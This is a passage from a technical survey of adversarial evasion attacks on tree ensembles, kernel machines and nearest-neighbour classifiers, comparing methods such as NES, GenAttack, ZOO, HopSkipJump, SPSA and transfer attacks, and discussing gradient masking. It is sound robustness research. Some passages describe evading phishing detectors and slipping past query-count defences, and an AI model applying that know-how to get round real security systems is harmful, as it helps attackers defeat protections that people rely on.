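The narrowest sigmoid reproduces the stump almost exactly but has almost no slope, while the widest has a slope but resembles the stump so little that an input that fools the smoothed model may not fool the real one. Castiglione and colleagues usually had more success with τ = 0.1 than with 0.001. On loan data, raising τ to 1 made the attack much less successful.

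They compared the method with NES and with GenAttack, which evolves perturbations by mutation and selection. The table shows XGBoost's accuracy when each feature could move by up to 20 percentile points, a much larger change than most budgets in this field allow:

| Dataset | No attack | NES | GenAttack | Smoothed trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Breast cancer | 96.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
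| Loans | 75.3% | 41.5% | 25.4% | 42.3% |

The gradient mainly saved time. In tests on random forests, the smoothed attack ran more than ten times as fast as NES and more than 100 times as fast as GenAttack. On the loan data, GenAttack fooled XGBoost far more often than the smoothed attack did, so the smoothed surface apparently misdirected the search or left it stuck. In a separate run, adding random noise to one feature at each step cut accuracy from 42.5% to 36.3%.

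### Borrowing a gradient from another model

Building a smoothed ensemble as a surrogate requires the target's own thresholds. An attacker without them can train a different kind of model on the target's answers to queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested how well adversarial examples transfer between several kinds of model, and found that 87.42% of those made on a logistic regression model also fooled a decision tree. Logistic regression is among the simplest differentiable models, and the attack needed no gradient from the tree. The paper also reports successful attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

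An ensemble may be harder to fool with transferred examples than a single tree, and transfer rates depend strongly on perturbation size. Transfer can also be unreliable against neural networks. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, examples made on surrogates with the target's architecture fooled the target at most 40.6% of the time, whereas ZOO succeeded every time.

The advantage of transfer is that it needs few queries. Once the surrogate is ready, each new adversarial example takes a little computation on the attacker's own machine and one query to check it. A detector that blocks users who send thousands of similar inputs might stop HopSkipJump but could easily miss a transfer attack.

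### What a missing gradient costs

An attacker who can differentiate a network gets a full gradient for the price of about three runs, so ten-step PGD costs about as much as 30 runs. The alternatives vary enormously:

| Attack | Target | Queries per input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (scores) | 50-layer network, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 73 on average | Fooled every image |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | CIFAR-10 network | 5,000 to 10,000 | Perturbations about as small as white-box attacks find |
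| Boundary distance (labels) | Boosted trees, MNIST | About 5,000 to 32,000 | Perturbations probably well above the minimum |
| ZOO (scores) | CIFAR-10 network | Up to 256,000 for each value of c | Perturbations 11% larger than with the true gradient |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first attack only has to succeed within a fixed budget, while the others look for the smallest change. Still, the number of runs depends more on the attacker's goal and method than on whether the target has a gradient. At a large budget, Square Attack needs only two or three times as many runs as PGD. ZOO needs thousands of times as many because it measures slopes one feature at a time.

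Attacks on tree-based detectors take fewer queries than attacks on image classifiers because tables have far fewer features than photographs. One round of ZOO over all 48 phishing features takes 96 queries, two per feature. The number of queries, which makes finite differences impractical for images, is therefore much less of an obstacle here. The main difficulty is choosing probes that cross the trees' thresholds.

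Hiding the detector's scores would help a defender more than a zero gradient does. Square Attack needs those scores, so an attacker who sees only "phishing" or "legitimate" would have to use a method such as HopSkipJump or a transfer attack. These are slower or less reliable, but they can still succeed.

### Changes that an attacker can really make

All the attacks in the follow-up treat features as independent numbers, and Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that they did not enforce the constraints that link features in real records. For example, the number of bytes in a network connection depends on the number of packets, so a perturbation that changes one without the other may describe a connection that can't exist. Phishers have more freedom because they write the page and choose its address.

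They describe their figures as bounds on how hard a realistic attack would be, but the figures could be too high or too low, because the simulated attack includes impossible changes and excludes possible ones. Consider a yes-or-no feature, coded 0 or 1, that is "yes" for half the pages. Its standard deviation is 0.5, and the largest budget allows a change of 0.15. No page can have the value 0.15, yet a tree with a threshold at 0.1 would respond to it. A real attacker could switch the feature from 0 to 1, but that is a change of two standard deviations, which exceeds every budget in the test. A better measure for such features is the number the attacker changes, or the total effort those changes would take.

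Rules about which records are valid can never hurt the defender, because they only remove attacker options. They can even make an input completely safe. In the stump example from the previous section, an attacker who couldn't change x1 could never flip the decision.

How much a detector benefits from limits on what an attacker can change depends on which features it relies on. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, the attacker could only add keywords but still easily evaded the linear detector. A developer can reduce the risk by basing decisions on features that are hard to fake, though this may lower accuracy on ordinary files.

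Validity rules can also lead testers to overestimate robustness. If a tester runs a standard attack and discards the invalid results, the success rate will fall, even if valid adversarial examples exist that the attack never looked for. The search itself has to follow the rules. For trees, many of these rules, such as a maximum number of bytes per packet, could be added as constraints to the integer programme of Kantchelian and colleagues. It would then find the smallest valid change that fools the detector, or prove that there isn't one.

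## Kernel machines compared with neural networks

Kernel machines, unlike decision trees, usually have a gradient that an attacker can use. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) nevertheless reports that they are harder to fool than normally trained neural networks, and sometimes harder than adversarially trained ones. This suggests that differentiability alone does not explain why neural networks are easy to fool. However, part of the kernel machines' advantage may be gradient masking, because their gradients can become very small or point in the wrong direction.

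### Similarity and its slope

A kernel machine keeps its training examples and scores a new input by its similarity to each of them:

```
f(x) = Σ_i  α_i · K(x, x_i)
```

The kernel K measures similarity, and training sets the weights α_i. With two labels, the sign of the score determines the label. If there are more than two, each label has its own weights, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. Support vector machines, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression all use this formula but differ in the loss that training minimises.

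The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, whose length scale σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance:

```
K(x, x_i) = exp( −‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ² )
```

The exponent has the slope (x_i − x)/σ² with respect to the input, so the chain rule gives:

```
gradient of f  =  Σ_i  α_i · K(x, x_i) · (x_i − x) / σ²
```

Each training example adds a vector to the gradient. The vector lies along the line between the example and the input, and its length depends on their similarity, so distant examples contribute almost nothing. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x_i‖/σ), decays more slowly with distance than the Gaussian kernel.

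| Distance in length scales | Gaussian similarity | Gaussian slope × σ | Laplacian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.271 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | 0.007 |

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so a small gradient doesn't stop it unless the computer rounds those components to zero. The gradient can also point the wrong way, which is a greater problem.

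### A misleading gradient

Suppose a kernel machine has two training examples on a line, one at 0 with weight +1 and one at 4 with weight −1. The decision boundary is halfway between them, at 2, whatever the kernel's length scale. An attacker starting at −1 must move more than 3 to the right to make the score negative.

| Length scale | Similarity to the example at 0 | Similarity to the example at 4 | Slope of the score | Direction that lowers the score |
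|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.458 | −0.083 | Right, towards the boundary |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.000004 | 0.607 | Left, away from the boundary |

With the shorter length scale, the example at 4 is too far away to affect the slope. The attacker moves away from the example at 0, and the score falls towards zero without changing sign. The minimal perturbation is the same in both cases, but following the gradient leads to it in only one.

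Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2013 attack on PDF detectors. Gaussian-kernel support vector machines were somewhat harder to evade than linear ones. At one kernel setting, evasion became much more likely once the attack also rewarded resemblance to legitimate files, as it did for the neural networks.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how the kernel's length scale affects attacks on MNIST classifiers. A plain gradient attack made a support vector machine misread every 1 as a 2 when the length scale was about 3.2. The attack succeeded on 36.3% of the 1s at a length scale of 2 and on 1.5% at a length scale of 1, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed above 98%.

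On all ten digits, with a length scale of 1, the plain attack succeeded about 24% of the time. Han and Rubinstein then followed the gradient of the leading label's score divided by the runner-up's, and succeeded every time. The total change per image was about 18, compared with 19 to 21 for linear support vector machines under the same attack, so the kernel machine was as fragile as a linear classifier despite the plain attack's low success rate.

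The ratio helps because its gradient depends on how fast each score changes relative to its size. For a single Gaussian similarity, that relative slope is (x_i − x)/σ², which doesn't shrink with distance. In the two-example case, the ratio sends the attacker to the right at either length scale. The method is less reliable when the runner-up's score is negative, and it succeeded on only 71.2% of digits in USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits from envelopes.

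### The 2026 comparison

Yadav and colleagues ran their main tests on FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of the MNIST digits). They compared kernel machines with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network called LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. They attacked each model with 100-step PGD and with the cross-entropy version of AutoAttack's APGD, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

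The kernel machines' lead over normally trained networks reached 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 with two. The largest two-class gap came from telling T-shirts from bags at ε = 20/255, where Gaussian logistic regression beat a fully connected network by 70.3 points. The table gives L∞ results for some of the ten-class models, all without adversarial training:

| Model | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
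|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 89.6% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |
| Ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| Logistic regression, Laplacian | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines did much better than the neural networks. On KMNIST, both networks did better than all three kernel machines at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the Gaussian support vector machine still did worse than LeNet at 20/255. The study's description of kernel machines as "consistently more robust" is too strong for these figures, because the kernel machines' advantage depends on the dataset and is greatest at large budgets.

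A model can have high robust accuracy simply because its ordinary accuracy is higher, so Yadav and colleagues also compared models input by input. For 388 FashionMNIST images that every model had classified correctly, they used binary search to find the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack worked. For the median image, logistic regression needed a larger perturbation than adversarially trained versions of both LeNet and the fully connected network. On KMNIST it needed nearly twice as large a perturbation.

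The most striking result is on KMNIST at 40/255, where Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. But those networks were trained at 16/255, so the test budget was two and a half times their training budget. Ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5%, and the support vector machine kept 3.9% according to the study's table, or 16.2% according to its text. The Gaussian kernel alone therefore doesn't explain the 73.4%.

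Yadav and colleagues also developed an approximate form of adversarial training for kernel machines. It penalises steep input slopes at the training examples. On KMNIST, the trained model was 88.4% accurate on unaltered images and 82.4% accurate at a perturbation size of 20/255. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

### How much could be masking?

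The study used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from scores, to check for masking. The attacker draws a random pattern of pluses and minuses, one per pixel, and nudges the whole image along the pattern and then against it. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along that pattern. Averaging over several patterns gives a rough gradient.

| KMNIST at ε = 40/255 | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
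|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Laplacian | 13.5% | 61.4% |
| Logistic regression, Laplacian | 12.5% | 42.7% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 3.9% | 58.9% |
| Random features, Laplacian | 71.2% | 8.1% |

The last row is a clear case of masking. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine with thousands of random waves, so it doesn't have to compare each input with every training example. For the Laplacian kernel, some of these waves have extremely high frequencies. A ripple of 0.001·sin(10,000x) changes the score by at most 0.001 but has a slope of up to 10, so such ripples can outweigh the useful part of the gradient. The ripple's average slope between two points 0.002 apart is at most 1, which helps explain why SPSA did so much better than PGD.

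For the kernel machines themselves, SPSA did less damage than PGD, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that their gradients were not masked. This check is weak for two reasons:

- SPSA used only 16 patterns per gradient, or 32 for logistic regression. With 784 pixels and 16 patterns, the random part of the estimate has about 49 times the squared length of the true gradient. SPSA would probably lose to PGD on a model with perfectly good gradients too.
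- The nudges changed each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. SPSA therefore measured almost the same local slope that PGD computes exactly. In the two-example case with a length scale of 1, it would also send the attacker to the left.

The cross-entropy loss may also have weakened the white-box attacks. Suppose ridge regression gives the correct label a score of 1 and the other nine labels 0. Cross-entropy then assigns the correct label a probability of 0.23 and each of the others 0.085. The attack therefore pushes towards all nine wrong labels about equally instead of towards the highest-scoring one, although rounding isn't a problem here. AutoAttack's rescaled loss, which the study didn't use, concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong label.

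Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this is unlikely because the loss surfaces should be smooth. However, the plain attack in Han and Rubinstein's experiment failed on three quarters of the images even though the surface was smooth.

The ridge regression figures on FashionMNIST seem more trustworthy than those for logistic regression. PGD cut the Laplacian ridge model's accuracy to 3.2% at 40/255, so the attack succeeded on most images, although it may have missed smaller perturbations that would also have worked. Under the same attack, the Laplacian logistic model's accuracy fell only from 33.8% at 32/255 to 30.6% at 40/255 and 26.0% at 55/255. A plateau like that can mean that the attack is failing. For the Gaussian logistic model behind the 73.4% figure, the study gives SPSA results on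 FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not on KMNIST.

A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on the slope at the original image. An attack on the ratio of scores would also be better. A defender can also certify inputs instead of attacking them, as with tree ensembles. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) presents a tool that does this for several kernels, including the Gaussian.

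### Less favourable results

The results on harder images were mixed. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one Gaussian-kernel machine classified only 62.6% of unaltered images correctly. The study's main comparison on SVHN did not include this machine. In that comparison, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as the fully connected network, and a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that learns which features matter, beat all the other models. On CIFAR-10, the study tested only five pairs of classes. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four pairs, by up to 4 percentage points, but LeNet matched the kernel machines under L2 attacks and did better than them under L∞ attacks.

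Yadav and colleagues tested tables of data with an attack that searches for valid records, using rules it infers from the dataset. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack at ε = 0.03, counting only valid records after it:

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 84.3% → 61.3% | 72.4% → 45.4% | 80.8% → 33.7% |
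| Phishing | 94.8% → 38.1% | 92.6% → 36.8% | 95.2% → 56.4% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% → 80.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 89.7% → 66.2% |

The network was clearly the most robust model on Adult, and on each of the other two datasets only one of the kernel models beat it. The ridge model's success on the bank data may mean little, because nearly nine in ten customers in that dataset declined the bank's offer and the model may favour the more common answer, as some boosted trees may have done on the fraud data.

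Earlier work also found kernel machines fragile. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that an attacker can reliably evade SVMs with simple gradient descent, even when the gradients come from a surrogate model. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". For regression, a test on pollution data in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) found that an L∞ perturbation of 0.1 cut the predictive score of kernel ridge regression from 0.38 to 0.15.

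Kantchelian and colleagues ranked a Gaussian-kernel machine first, but they attacked that model only by gradient descent, so their ranking doesn't settle the disagreement. Yadav and colleagues attribute their more favourable results to the Laplacian kernel and to careful tuning of the Gaussian one. That tuning includes the length scale, which affects both a model's true robustness and how useful its gradient is to an attacker.

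### Margin, length scale and learned features

One possible explanation for genuine robustness is the margin. A Gaussian kernel machine is a linear classifier in a much larger space, where two inputs a distance r apart are separated by

```
√(2 − 2K)  ≤  r / σ
```

If an input lies a distance m from the boundary in feature space, the attacker must therefore move it by at least σ·m in input space. With σ = 2 and m = 0.5, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 1 can succeed. Support vector machines are trained to make m large for the training examples. This doesn't prove that they are more robust than neural networks, and Yadav and colleagues leave a theoretical comparison of the margins to future work.

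The value of m also depends on σ, so the formula does not necessarily favour long length scales. In the study, shorter length scales generally made Laplacian ridge regression more robust to strong attacks, often with some loss of ordinary accuracy. The results for the Gaussian kernel were less regular. The gain in robustness is plausibly real, because a short length scale gives the closest examples most of the influence. Take an input 5 units from an example of its own class and 6 from one of another class. With a Gaussian length scale of 4, the closer example counts 1.4 times as much as the other, and with a length scale of 1, about 245 times as much. With a short length scale, the boundary therefore runs roughly midway between examples of opposing classes, as far from both as possible.

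But short length scales also make the gradient fade, so they could raise measured robustness without raising true robustness. Han and Rubinstein found that their plain attack failed more often when support vectors of opposite classes were many length scales apart, and took this as a sign of a more secure model. Since the ratio attack succeeded on every image at every length scale they tried in the ten-digit experiments, the separation may predict only when the plain attack will fail.

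The third candidate is the absence of learned features. An ordinary kernel fixes in advance how much each feature counts towards similarity, whereas a network learns this from the data. Recursive feature machines allow a closer test, because they add feature learning to the same kind of model. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Fit an ordinary kernel machine.
2. Compute its input gradient at every training example.
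3. For every pair of features, multiply their slopes together and average the products over the examples.
4. Use these averages as weights when measuring distance, and fit the machine again.

Suppose the average squared slope is 9 along the first feature and 1 along the second, and the average product of the two slopes is zero. In the next round, changing the first feature by 0.1 counts as a change of 0.3. Similarity therefore falls fastest in the directions the model was already most sensitive to, which are the same directions an attacker would choose.

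Yadav and colleagues found that additional rounds reduced the robust accuracy of Laplacian machines. Their SVHN results for a Gaussian kernel show the exchange most clearly:

| SVHN | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feature learning | 62.6% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 34.4% |
| With feature learning | 82.5% | 56.6% | 36.1% | 21.3% |

Feature learning raised ordinary accuracy by 20 points but made the model less robust to perturbations of 4/255 or more. This is better evidence about learned features than a comparison with neural networks, which differ from kernel machines in many other ways. However, feature learning helped against attacks on the phishing data. A fixed kernel also does not guarantee robustness. A very wide network can behave during training almost like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, and *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial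 Robustness?* (2022) found that classifiers built on such kernels also rely on fragile features of the data.

### Nearest neighbours

As the length scale shrinks, a Gaussian kernel machine with equal weights approaches a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. In the two-example case, the nearest-neighbour boundary is also at 2, so the attacker at −1 still has to move 3 to the right. But the nearest-neighbour output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero.

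*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how the training examples divide the input space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closest to one example. A 1-nearest-neighbor classifier gives every point in a cell the same label, so its decision boundary consists of the faces between cells with different labels. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019), the size of the minimal perturbation is the distance from the input to the nearest cell with a different label.

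For example, take two training examples of class A at 0 and 0.8, and one of class B at 1. An input at 0.2 is labeled A. The cell of class B begins at 0.9, halfway between 0.8 and 1, so the minimal perturbation is 0.7. Moving the input by 0.3, to the midpoint between 0 and 1, would leave it labeled A, because the example at 0.8 is closer to that point than the one at 1.

Each training example has a guaranteed safe distance, which *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) gives as half the distance to its nearest neighbour, because any point closer than that is still in the example's cell. New inputs have no such guarantee and can lie right beside a boundary.

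An attacker can find the exact minimal L2 perturbation without a gradient and without computing the whole Voronoi diagram. That computation is infeasible for images, because the work grows roughly as n^(d/2) for n training examples with d features, or n^392 for MNIST. Each cell is the set of points that satisfy n − 1 linear inequalities, one for every other training example, so finding its closest point to the input is a standard convex problem. The attacker solves that problem for every example with a different label and takes the smallest distance.
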